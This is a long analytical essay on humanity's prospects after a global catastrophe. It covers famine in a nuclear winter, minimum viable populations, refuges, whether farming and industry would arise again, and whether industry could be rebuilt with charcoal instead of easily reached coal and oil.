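Industrial resilient foods would be of little use if industry collapsed, because they need gas, power and working factories. After a large nuclear war, survivors might face both cold and the loss of industry. If cold halved the harvest and the loss of fertiliser and fuel halved what was left, farms would produce a quarter of their normal output. The 2022 famine estimates include only the loss from cold, so they may be too low for the countries at war, even if they assume too much soot.

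### How far to trust the plans

No country has ever tried to replace a large part of its food supply in a year or two. Engineers understand each step of making protein from gas-fed microbes or sugar from wood, but estimates of how fast they could expand production assume that thousands of builders and suppliers would switch to the work almost at once. Some parts of the plan, such as growing potatoes in the tropics, are close to what farmers already do, so they are much more plausible than quickly building $530 billion worth of factories.

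The research also comes from a small number of people. Denkenberger co-authored several of the studies that Jehn cites on resilient foods, and Jehn wrote his review with extensive help from ALLFED. Many of the nuclear winter studies, including those that predict mass famine, use the same few climate simulations. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. ALLFED has an interest in showing that its solutions work, though its researchers also call for trials that could prove them wrong.

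Trade and public order are a bigger problem than technology. Jehn sees no barrier in physics or current technology to producing enough food for humanity in a nuclear winter, but he says researchers have barely studied how countries would keep trading and cooperating. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, governments restricted exports to protect their own people, which drove prices up further, although the shortage was tiny compared with that of a nuclear winter. If they did the same after a nuclear war, countries that import their food could starve while others still had some to spare. Without continued trade and aid, poor countries would probably suffer severe malnutrition, even if richer ones successfully expanded production of resilient foods.

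Hunger could also destroy the order these plans require, since people in the famines Dirks reviewed stopped sharing as the shortage continued. The hypothetical American schedule needs strict rationing for two years before the factories can feed everyone, so a government would have to keep people's trust for most of that time while supplying little new food.

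## How few survivors would be too few?

The worst estimate of famine deaths in a nuclear winter is more than five billion, which would still leave about a billion people alive. For humanity to die out, a catastrophe would have to kill far more people, or the survivors would have to die out afterwards. Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes and judged how likely the survivors of each were to die out within about a generation. She left out later, unrelated disasters and centuries of technological stagnation. She expressed her judgements in words, and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) lists the probabilities she attached to them.

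| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Verdict on extinction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely | 10% to 30% |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe does no other damage.

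She is optimistic mainly because any catastrophe that spares some people will hit some places less hard than others. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the south. People could probably still farm in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa.

Radiation would be uneven too. A 1983 study of a 10,000-megaton war found that fallout would kill any adult across about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. Rodriguez puts today's American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would reduce that share to 7.5% if the area simply scales with megatonnage. An area that size could still include the homes of millions or even billions of people, since 95% of humanity lives on a tenth of the land. Some of the world's 440 or so power reactors might also melt down,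 but the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to only about 2% of Australia.

One commenter on her study thought that even 1% was too high for the 90% case, because the 800 million survivors would roughly equal the world's population in 1750 and farmers now have much better crops and knowledge. The comparison seems fair for the years after the cold lifts, but the people of 1750 did not have to get through several years of failed harvests first.

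### Many groups and one shared cause

Rodriguez supports her verdicts with a simple calculation. If the survivors live in n separate groups, each with the same probability p of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is p^n. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

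The number of groups matters more here than the number of people. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out (p = 99%), 800,000 survivors have a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 800 groups of 1,000, a 45% chance in 80 groups of 10,000, and a 92% chance in eight groups of 100,000. Larger groups ought to be safer, though, because more of their members will know how to farm or fish, and they can lose many people and survive. Rodriguez would put p no higher than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000, which lowers the overall extinction risks to at most about 1 in 5,000 and 17%.

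Her turning point fits the formula quite well. At p = 99%, extinction becomes more likely than not once there are fewer than 69 groups. With 100 to 1,000 people per group, that is about 7,000 to 69,000 survivors.

As Rodriguez acknowledges, the weak point is the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too shocked or distrustful to cooperate. To allow for this, let q be the probability that a shared cause kills every group. The chance of extinction is then q + (1 − q) × p^n. The table shows the result when p is 99%.

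| Probability of a shared cause (q) | 80 groups | 800 groups | 8,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.03% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 45% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 45% | 1.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.03% | 10% |

With 800 groups, the shared cause accounts for most of the risk once q exceeds 1 in 3,000. Above that value, ten times as many groups would make almost no difference to the risk.

Uncertainty about p has the same effect. Suppose we are 90% sure that p is 99%, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 99.99%, because farming after the catastrophe turns out to be harder than expected. If it is 99.99%, there is a 92% chance that all 800 groups die out, so the overall risk is about 9%, nearly 300 times the original figure. This may be why Rodriguez gives a risk of 10% to 30% for the 99.99% case, although her formula gives a tiny risk for many small groups. Her main worries there are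 that disasters might be more frequent or severe than she assumes, and that groups might avoid each other. Either would raise p for many groups at once.

The clearest example of a shared cause is someone trying to kill everyone. Another commenter on her study expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from possible future arsenals of millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. Distance protects groups from a local drought or epidemic, but much less from an enemy who is looking for them.

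### How small a group can last

The minimum viable population depends partly on inbreeding. In the simplest model of population genetics, a population with N breeding members loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation. A group with 50 breeding members loses 1% a generation, or about 18% over 20 generations (roughly 500 years), while a group with 500 loses about 2% in that time. The loss slows as numbers grow, so a small group that multiplies quickly can do better than a somewhat larger one that doesn't.

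Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The economist Robin Hanson uses 100 people living close together. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), he notes that groups of about 70 people seem to have founded the populations of both Polynesia and the Americas. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases. Hanson also mentions that some researchers put the minimum for a sexual species much higher, at about 10,000, which may have been the size of the first human population.

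The low estimates are biased because we know about the small founding groups that succeeded, which left descendants whose genes we can study, but not about groups of the same size that died out. The founders of Polynesia were also skilled sailors and farmers, not a random sample of people who had just lived through a catastrophe.

Chance can also wipe out a small group, which may lose its harvest or most of its women of childbearing age in one bad year. A commenter objected that Rodriguez defines the minimum by genetic variety alone, whereas biologists normally include such accidents. If so, her lower figure of 100 looks optimistic. The threshold affects how likely a disaster is to leave too few survivors, because disasters that leave a thousand people are more likely than those that leave a hundred. Hanson makes this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

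Who survives matters as well. Rodriguez looked at cases in which most survivors were submarine crews, and guessed that there might be one woman to every 99 men. Ten thousand survivors at that ratio would include only about 100 women.

The survivors would also have to be in the same place. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. For groups of 100, it would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez expects people to meet at rivers, on roads and in the cities where they go to scavenge. She also assumes that they could drive for five to ten years on leftover fuel, though a commenter says that petrol goes off within three to six months. Contact would be slower without cars, but survivors would have a generation to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire on foot.

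### How fast numbers would grow back

A population that grows at a steady rate r takes ln(N/N₀)/r years to return to its old size N from N₀ survivors. If 90% of people die, N/N₀ is 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.3. At 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, recovery takes 2.3/0.022, or about 105 years.

| Deaths | Growth per year | Years to regain the old population |
|---|---|---|
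| 90% | 2.2%, as in the 1960s | 105 |
| 90% | 1% | 230 |
| 99.999% | 1% | 1,150 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 6,900 |
| All but 100 people | 0.07% | 26,000 |

Rodriguez gives the figures in the top three rows in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, though the rounding there differs slightly (for example, 1,200 years for the loss of 99.999%). The last row uses Hanson's starting point of 100 people. He thinks they could restore humanity's numbers and productivity within 20,000 years.

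Growth rates matter more than death tolls. Rodriguez gives 1% a year as the growth rate of farming societies, but Hanson says the world's farming population doubled only about every thousand years, or 0.07% a year. That long-run average includes famines, plagues and periods when people had already filled the good land, so survivors in an almost empty world might multiply much faster, as settlers in the early United States did. But spare land does not guarantee fast growth, since Europe's population took about 250 years to recover from the Black Death.

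Two other assumptions are optimistic. The world's population grew by 2.2% a year in the 1960s with the help of vaccines, antibiotics and modern farming, which the survivors might have lost. And traditional farming could feed at most about three billion people, so the population could not return to eight billion unless people also rebuilt industry.

Slow growth would also keep a small population in danger for longer. At 1% a year, 8,000 survivors would become 80,000 in about 230 years. At 0.07%, they would need more than 3,000 years, and in that time a shock that a larger population could survive might wipe them out.

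### Reasons for doubt

Rodriguez says she is biased towards optimism and tends to assume that people will do whatever is technically possible. One of her biggest doubts is about damage that lasts for thousands of years. Nuclear winter would end within about a decade, but some catastrophes might leave the world too hot to farm.

MacAskill and the researcher John Halstead describe one way this could happen, which they call a double catastrophe. Two great powers spend decades in an arms race, burn huge amounts of coal and give up on climate agreements. They then fight a war that destroys the industry needed to remove the carbon from the air. The survivors would face extreme heat without air conditioning for themselves or their animals. In the interview, Wiblin imagines up to 17°C of warming, which might leave only Antarctica comfortable. He and Rodriguez think the scenario is unlikely because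 so many things would have to go wrong together, and neither could see how it would kill everyone. But it could confine humanity to a small area for a very long time, and such heat would affect every group at once.

Groups might also avoid each other after a pandemic or a war. Rodriguez expects this to last for months or years, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do it for a generation, because larger groups can divide up the work and produce more. Avoidance would stop disease from passing between groups and make their fates more independent, but it would also leave each group smaller and more fragile.

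A more serious worry is that most people don't know how to live off the land where they are. *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes and which sea ice was old enough to have lost its salt and give drinkable water. In Australia, Burke and Wills died in a region where one of the few edible plants, nardoo, slowly drains the body of vitamin B1 unless it is prepared correctly.

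Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have knives, lighters, salt and libraries, and time to learn while leftover supplies lasted. She looked in the *SAS Survival Handbook* for the facts that would have saved Henrich's explorers and found almost all of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Henrich had already told her which facts to look for, and the explorers did not know what they were missing. Her better argument is that most of the world's one to two billion small-scale farmers would not need a handbook. Even if only one in 10,000 of them survived, at least 100,000 people could already feed themselves in a place they knew, provided the climate there stayed much the same.

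Survivors might also fight with whatever weapons remained. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves could use nuclear or biological weapons. A commenter replied that some groups might regain the ability to use them long before anyone restored treaties, stable governments or a balance of power. That would be most dangerous if everyone left alive were in one region, such as Australia.

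### Whether refuges would help

Hanson's case for refuges starts from the statistics of disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that one exceeds a severity s is roughly proportional to s^−α, where α is a constant. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41, so a war that kills at least ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times rarer. If that pattern holds for the very largest wars, they account for most of the expected deaths.

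Whether a refuge could help depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, a disaster would leave either a great many people or nobody, and only prevention could help. If people differ a great deal, for example because some live in remote places, more disasters would leave close to the minimum of 100 survivors. A refuge with a small permanent population might then save the species.

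Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, disputes part of the statistics. Unlike wars, earthquakes have an obvious limit on their size, set by the strength of rock, so the pattern for earthquakes must stop holding long before they become global catastrophes.

Beckstead's main argument is that a refuge matters only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Few scenarios meet all three conditions. Hostile AI or self-replicating nanotechnology would probably kill the people in the refuge too. Hurricanes would leave plenty of survivors outside, and the people inside would eventually have to come out into a permanently damaged climate. He found only two proposed disasters in which a refuge might plausibly hold the only survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone,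 and nuclear bombs with cobalt casings, which would spread unusually long-lasting fallout. He thinks even a pandemic would be very unlikely to leave survivors only in a refuge.

Many people already live in something like a refuge. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with crews of more than 100 who can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and have little exposure to infection from outsiders.

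The group calculation supports Beckstead's doubts. A refuge with the same weaknesses as everywhere else only raises the number of groups from 800 to 801. A refuge is valuable if it can survive a shared cause that kills all the other groups, so it has to differ from them. Beckstead sees the most promise in isolation and in keeping together people who have planned how to cooperate.

COVID-19 was a partial test of isolation. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams studied China and Australia in the first two years of the pandemic. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) summarises their 2022 paper as showing that refuges are politically viable and can protect whole populations. China is a striking example because it has long land borders and more than a billion people. But both countries kept trading throughout, and Australia reopened once most of its people were vaccinated. A refuge from a much deadlier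 disease might have to manage without imports and stay isolated for far longer.

Islands are easier to close off. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have compared island countries as refuges from pandemics and from nuclear winter, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland do well on both. Australia and New Zealand also grow much more food than their people eat, and they lie in the Southern Hemisphere, which a northern nuclear war would cool less. They still import much of their fuel, medicine and machinery, so they would be better at keeping people alive than at keeping industry running.

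Some people hope a settlement on Mars could be the ultimate refuge. Zach Weinersmith, who co-wrote a sceptical book on space settlement, told 80,000 Hours that a settlement there would probably need about a million people, and perhaps far more, to survive losing contact with Earth. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, and it assumed great advances in AI and robotics. The minimum is much higher than on Earth because 100 survivors here could breathe the air, drink from rivers and learn to farm with hand tools, while people on Mars would need a complete industrial economy to make their air, water and spare parts.

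When Rodriguez suggested that AI might solve the technical problems much sooner than expected, Weinersmith accepted that this was possible but replied that people would have the same technology on Earth. Moving large masses through space also creates a danger, because an object that hits the ground at three kilometres a second releases about as much energy as its own weight in TNT. If the aim is only to keep some people alive, he thinks it would be much easier to dig a hole or build a city underwater, since even an Earth with a ruined climate would be far more habitable than Mars.

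## Would farming and industry arise a second time?

A population that grew back from a few thousand survivors might still be foragers or peasants. One way to judge whether its descendants would farm, found states and industrialise is to ask how often people have done each independently. People invented farming and founded states in several regions that had no contact with one another, so both would probably return if the climate allowed. Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there, so its return is less certain. How much less certain depends on why it began only once, which historians have never agreed on.

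### Farming came many times, but only after the ice age

Hunter-gatherers invented farming in at least seven regions between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) lists the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, northern China, southern China, the Andes, Mexico and eastern North America. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, puts the number at eleven or more. States later formed in several of these places. A study described in Jehn's essay *How long until recovery after collapse?* covered most of the societies that created states and found that nearly all had taken up farming first.

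Our species lived for some 200,000 years without farming, and then people on four continents took it up within about 7,000 years. They can't all have copied one another, so something must have changed worldwide. The leading explanation is that crops need a mild, stable climate, which began when the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago.

Matranga objects that people had lived near the equator in a similar climate for tens of thousands of years without farming. He thinks the decisive change was stronger seasons. By 12,000 years ago, slow shifts in the Earth's orbit and tilt had given the Northern Hemisphere a bigger contrast between summer and winter sunlight than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Where food was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, people stored it and settled near their stores. Settled people who handled seeds all year could then learn to plant them.

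He finds that places with an 8°C larger temperature difference between summer and winter took up farming 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier. His theory makes four predictions about each of the seven regions, and the archaeological record supports 22 of the 28. In Mexico, though, people farmed first and settled down later. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, casts doubt on the idea that any single cause fits every region.

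On either account, the many inventions of farming are evidence of what people do in a climate like that of the past 12,000 years. Rodriguez relied on this evidence in a draft from 2019 and 2020, and expected farming to return within years once the climate was suitable. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because of extreme climate change. After such warming, temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years, about as long as our species has existed. If the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, their successes would be weak evidence that farming would return, and the 200,000 years without farming might be the better guide. She did not say how likely such warming is.

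The two theories imply different amounts of harm from the warming. If farming needs mild, steady weather, extreme heat could rule it out over much of the world. If it needs strong seasons, a hotter world would still have them, and people would still have reason to store food wherever storable food grew. Survivors would also inherit the wheat, rice and maize that earlier farmers bred, so they would have to start again from wild grasses only if they lost both the seed and the skills to farm it.

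### Why there was only one industrial revolution

Evolutionary biologists have long debated whether life would take similar forms if it began again. Eyes evolved many times, so they would probably evolve again, but a trait that evolved once may have been a fluke. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2019) applies this reasoning to societies in *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*. Farming arose independently many times and industry only once, so he sees good reason to expect farming to return after a collapse and much less reason to expect industry to. He adds that China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients for industry, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise, so Britain's success looks to him like a "lucky shot".

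In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, the researcher Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2020), suggests another reason why industry arose only once. It may be as likely to arise as farming, but it spread so fast that it reached other societies before they could develop their own. He calls this very speculative and says he had not checked how far apart the inventions of farming were.

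The dates support him. Matranga estimates that Near Eastern crops spread into Europe at about a kilometre a year. At that speed they would have taken some 6,000 years to reach northern China, and by then people there were domesticating millet. Steam engines and spinning machines, by contrast, spread across western Europe and to the United States within decades, and Japan was industrialising about a century after Britain. If independent industrial revolutions normally come many centuries apart, as the inventions of farming did, we should not expect to have seen a second one yet.

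Industry's fast spread from Britain explains why no independent industrial revolution followed, but not why none came earlier, during the 5,000 years in which Egypt, China, India and other regions had cities and states. One commenter on Aird's post found even that gap encouraging, because people took hundreds of thousands of years to invent farming and only about 10,000 more to develop industry. Aird replied that the number of people who lived in each period may matter more than its length. Farming societies were far larger than bands of foragers, so they had many more potential inventors.

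The economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975) that one case can't show why England industrialised before France. He treated the date of the decisive inventions in cotton spinning as depending on both a country's circumstances and chance, which can't be separated with a single observation. Some of England's supposed advantages may even have held it back. He compared England's lead to Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal in the 1932–33 FA Cup, which did not show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

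Chance may have decided which country industrialised first, even if some country was almost bound to do so. Crafts suggested that, as of 1700, the decisive inventions could have been almost certain to appear somewhere before 1800. For a world recovering from collapse, whether the conditions Europe shared in 1700 would return matters far more than whether Britain or France would industrialise first.

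### What Britain had

van Neuss (2015), in *Why did the Industrial Revolution Start in Britain?*, found scholars still heatedly debating the causes. The table gives the main explanations and what each implies for a rerun.

| Explanation | What made the difference | What a rerun would need |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Many people with money to spend on goods | Peace, trade and a large population, which several societies have had |
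| Coal and colonies | Cheap fuel, and land and silver from the Americas | Fuel within reach, and distant sources of raw materials |
| High wages, cheap energy | Machines cost less than the workers they replaced | Scarce labour close to cheap fuel |
| Institutions and useful knowledge | Science and craft improved each other, and politics let new methods win | A culture that may be rare, unless survivors inherited it |

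The historian Kenneth Pomeranz asked, "Why wasn't England the Yangzi Delta?", a question O'Brien takes up in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* The delta was among the richest parts of China, and Pomeranz thought the two regions were at a similar economic level until about 1800, when coal and American land let Britain pull ahead. If he is right, reindustrialisation would depend heavily on how much fuel people could still reach. However, newer estimates put the start of the divergence at around 1700, which suggests that earlier causes mattered more than he thought.

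The economist Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and energy was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour. On this view a catastrophe might help industry arise again, since it would make workers scarce, as the Black Death did. But the economist Gregory Clark, whom Rodriguez cites, found that wages returned to their old trend within a century of the plague. A small population would also buy fewer goods, so inventing machines would be less profitable.

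Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives most weight to what he calls useful knowledge. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) explains his theory. Before the eighteenth century, people could make things without understanding why their methods worked, in what Mokyr describes as "a world of engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Occasionally someone made a breakthrough, such as the windmill or the printing press, and craftsmen improved it until they ran out of ideas. Without theory, they could not tell promising work from hopeless work, and people wasted money on perpetual motion machines.

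In Mokyr's account, the Enlightenment connected people who studied nature with people who made things. Better theories led to better techniques, and better techniques and instruments gave theorists new facts to explain. Britain also had unusually many skilled mechanics who could turn a drawing into a working engine. Its Parliament let rival interests bargain, which made it harder for people who stood to lose from a machine to stop it. In Danzig in 1579, by contrast, the city council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned.

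Allen and Mokyr may both be partly right, as researchers have found some support for each. Voth's *Culture and the Great Escape* describes a study of English counties by Morgan Kelly and colleagues, in which the supply of mechanical skill predicted where the textile industry grew. Literacy, access to capital and closeness to coal did not. Counties with low wages in 1760 later had more textile workers, the opposite of what Allen's theory predicts, but his theory is about differences between countries, so a comparison of counties can't refute it. Voth and his colleagues found that threshing machines spread faster where the navy had taken more men during the Napoleonic Wars, and faster still where there were more apprentices in mechanical trades.

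Mokyr's broader claim about culture is harder to test. Voth notes that in the Midlands, where James Watt built his steam engines, most local businessmen seem to have treated science as entertainment. If Mokyr is right, industrialising again would be very hard for people who had lost everything, but much easier for people who still had the scientific method and a few good textbooks.

### Were Rome and Song China near misses?

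Under the Roman Empire in the first centuries BC and AD, population, coal output and trade all grew, and Romans bought more meat and manufactured goods. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had movable type, blast furnaces, magnetic compasses, water-powered textile machines and ships that could carry up to 600 tons. Registered households nearly tripled, from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. Officials may simply have become better at registering people, but government salt sales also more than doubled between 995 and 1078, which suggests that the population did grow, since people eat about the same amount of salt whether they are rich or poor.

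Rodriguez cites the economic historian Eric Jones, who sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution in Song China. The boom stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols conquered the dynasty. If the invasion is all that stopped it, at least three societies (Rome, Song China and Britain) had a chance to industrialise within about 1,700 years, and only Britain did. By that crude count, a world of large trading states might take only two or three thousand years to industrialise.

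Mokyr rejects the label because bursts of growth had always ended. The Academy lists Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Golden Age and seventeenth-century Sweden, where income per person rose for decades and then stopped. Rome had fine philosophy and geometry but seldom used them to improve farming or cloth-making. China relied on experience rather than experiment, and the imperial court controlled much of its technology. Chinese clockmaking and shipbuilding even went backwards.

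Mokyr has the better case on China, since the country later had long periods of peace under the Ming and Qing dynasties and still did not industrialise. Rome is harder to judge, but if Devereaux is right that its prosperity depended more on institutions than on technology, it was probably getting more out of old methods rather than moving towards new ones. These societies show that large markets and clever inventions can appear repeatedly, but they are weak evidence that industry was about to follow.

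### How long might the wait be?

Rodriguez tried to estimate how long industry would take to start once farming exists. She assumed that industry has the same small chance of starting every year, so the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is m years, the chance that industry has started by year t is 1 − e^(−t/m). Her best guess for m is 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. This gives a 5% chance of industry within 513 years and a 95% chance within 29,957, which she rounds to a range of 500 to 30,000 years.

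She says this range reflects a 50% chance that a rerun would have industrialised by the time Britain did. That does not quite fit, because an average wait of 10,000 years gives a 63% chance of industry within 10,000 years. For a 50% chance, the average has to be 10,000 / ln 2, or about 14,400 years. In her pessimistic case, only 10% of reruns would have industrialised by that date, and her average of 90,000 years is close to the correct figure.

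| Chance of industry within 10,000 years | Average wait (years) | 5% chance by year | 95% chance by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (her best guess) | 10,000 | 500 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 14,400 | 740 | 43,000 |
| 10% | 95,000 | 4,900 | 284,000 |

The error is small compared with the uncertainty, because we have observed only one wait, of about 10,000 years. If the average wait were 195,000 years, 5% of histories would still industrialise within 10,000 years, and if it were 3,300 years, 5% would take at least 10,000 years. We can't tell from one event which average in this range is right, though the highest is nearly 60 times the lowest. Even this range may be too narrow, because only people in a history where industry arose can ask whether it would arise again.

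The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. If industry depends on markets, skills or knowledge, its yearly chance should rise as these build up. If that chance starts at zero and rises steadily, with a 50% chance of industry by year 10,000 as before, the chance that industry has returned reaches 5% after about 2,700 years and 95% after about 20,800. Both a very quick return and a very long wait are therefore less likely than under a constant chance.

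Rodriguez's waiting times are for people who start with farming and nothing else. Survivors of a modern collapse would have less coal and oil that was easy to extract than the British had, but they would have ruins, machines and books. David Manheim, another commenter on Aird's post, thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the knowledge that progress was possible. People who had seen the remains of an aircraft would know that somebody had once built one.

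## Could industry be rebuilt without easy coal and oil?

Britain industrialised using thick coal seams close to its towns and ports. Miners and drillers have since taken much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors of a collapse would have to dig deeper, move to the remaining deposits or find substitutes. In his essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell concluded "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". MacAskill recommended the essay in 2022 as the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of, so very few people have worked on the question.

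### What people burned coal for

Coal was most important as a source of heat. Ironworkers need about 1,500°C to get iron from its ore, and makers of glass, brick, lime and cement also need very hot kilns. Ironmaking also needs carbon from the fuel to remove the oxygen combined with the iron in the ore.

Coal is hard to replace in ironmaking. In *Iron, How Did They Make It?* (ACOUP, 2020), Devereaux writes that wood was by far the largest input before coal, and that dung, a common cooking fuel, does not seem to burn hot enough. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can boil water for a turbine, but Dartnell thinks they would have difficulty reaching blast-furnace temperatures, so he concludes that people would have to burn something.

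The other uses of fossil fuel are easier to replace. Coal drove steam engines, but electric motors could now do most of the same work. Water had also driven some of the first factories, including Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Coal and oil are also raw materials for chemicals, some of which survivors could get from wood, according to Rodriguez's summary of Dartnell's book. They would bake the wood in a sealed metal box, cool the fumes into a liquid, and distil it to separate acetone, methanol, acetic acid, turpentine and pitch. This would supply workshops but not a plastics industry.

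Factories today usually make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen from natural gas. From 1905 a Norwegian company made it with hydroelectric power instead.

### How much is left

The World Coal Association, an industry body, estimates that the world has about 133 years of coal left, according to Building the World, a blog. At the current rate of nearly nine billion tonnes a year, that is more than a trillion tonnes. The United States alone has about 250 billion tonnes. The world total includes deep seams that survivors could not reach without pumps, ventilation and powered cutting machines, so it doesn't show how much coal people could dig with simple tools.

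Rodriguez notes that in 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal, double Britain's output in 1850. She thinks enough fuel remains for civilisation to recover once or even a few times, but is much less sure it could do so many times. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell also said that plenty of coal remains near the surface, particularly in China and Russia. His essay had imagined a world without such coal, such as one that collapses a century or two from now.

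The Wyoming mine is weaker evidence than its output suggests, because its owners use explosives, giant excavators and long trains. People with shovels and carts would get only a small fraction as much coal. The mine is also far from the sea, whereas much of Britain's coal was close to navigable water. Survivors in Australia or New Zealand could use their own coal, but those in places without any could not easily import it until they had rebuilt ships and railways.

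The remaining oil would be harder and more expensive to extract, because companies drill the best and cheapest fields first, as *The great energy descent (short version)* explains. Much of it lies under deep water or in rock that must be fractured before the oil will flow. Dartnell suspects that survivors would struggle to reach it, and that any oil left in refinery tanks might have leaked or burned by the time they were ready to use it. But oil mattered little in the first century of industrialisation, so a lack of it would make a later stage of rebuilding harder without preventing the first steps.

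### Iron from trees

Before coal, ironworkers used charcoal, which is wood heated with little air until mostly carbon remains. Dartnell believes that Brazil still smelts much of its steel with charcoal, so the method works in a modern industry. But Brazil's ironworks also have lorries and machinery that run on oil.

The main limit on growing fuel is land. Woodcutters can harvest the same woodland indefinitely by coppicing, which means cutting trees such as ash or willow down to a stump and letting them resprout for five to 15 years. Dartnell estimates that an acre of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's yields four to five tonnes of fuel a year, or 10 to 12 tonnes per hectare. Fast-growing willow or miscanthus grass could produce four times as much.

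Half a hectare of broadleaf coppice could supply roughly enough charcoal to make one tonne of iron a year, if an efficient furnace uses one tonne of charcoal per tonne of iron and each tonne of charcoal takes five tonnes of wood. A crude furnace might use four tonnes of charcoal, and wasteful charcoal burners might need seven tonnes of wood for each, so the same amount of iron would take two to three hectares.

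By 1850 Britain was making more than two million tonnes of iron a year. Making that much with charcoal would have taken about a million hectares of coppice with the efficient furnaces and more than five million with the crude ones, out of 23 million hectares in Great Britain. Dartnell equates a hectare of coppice with five to ten tonnes of coal a year, so replacing all 50 million tons of coal that Britain mined in 1850, for iron and everything else, would have taken five to ten million hectares. Much of that land was used to grow food.

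The same figures can be used to estimate how many people wood could support. Britain had about 21 million people in 1850 and mined roughly 2.4 tons of coal per person, as much energy as a quarter to half a hectare of coppice would supply in a year. Rodriguez says that the average European today uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, equivalent to about five tonnes of coal, or the yearly growth of half a hectare to a hectare of coppice. The table compares these needs with the world's forests, which cover about four billion hectares.

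| Population | Share of forest area needed at Britain's 1850 level | Share needed at Europe's level today |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.5–1% | 1–2% |
| 800 million | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| 3 billion | 19–38% | 38–75% |
| 8 billion | 50–100% | 100–200% |

These shares would be higher in most places, since wild forest grows more slowly than good coppice and much of it is far from where people live. Even so, 80 million survivors would have far more wood than they needed. Dartnell expects forest to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two.

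The surplus would shrink as the population grew. At 1% a year, 80 million people would become three billion, roughly the most that traditional farming might feed, in about 360 years. Farmers would by then be competing with charcoal burners for land. England had a similar problem in the sixteenth century. People had felled the woods near the towns, fuel prices rose and buyers turned to coal. The survivors would have a few centuries to develop other energy sources before facing the same shortage.

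The interviewer Rob Wiblin was more hopeful, because as charcoal became expensive, people would save it for the jobs that needed it most. That seems right for daily life, since people can live with fewer bricks and less glass. But expensive charcoal would still slow growth, because rails, machines and dams take a lot of iron and cement.

### Power without coal

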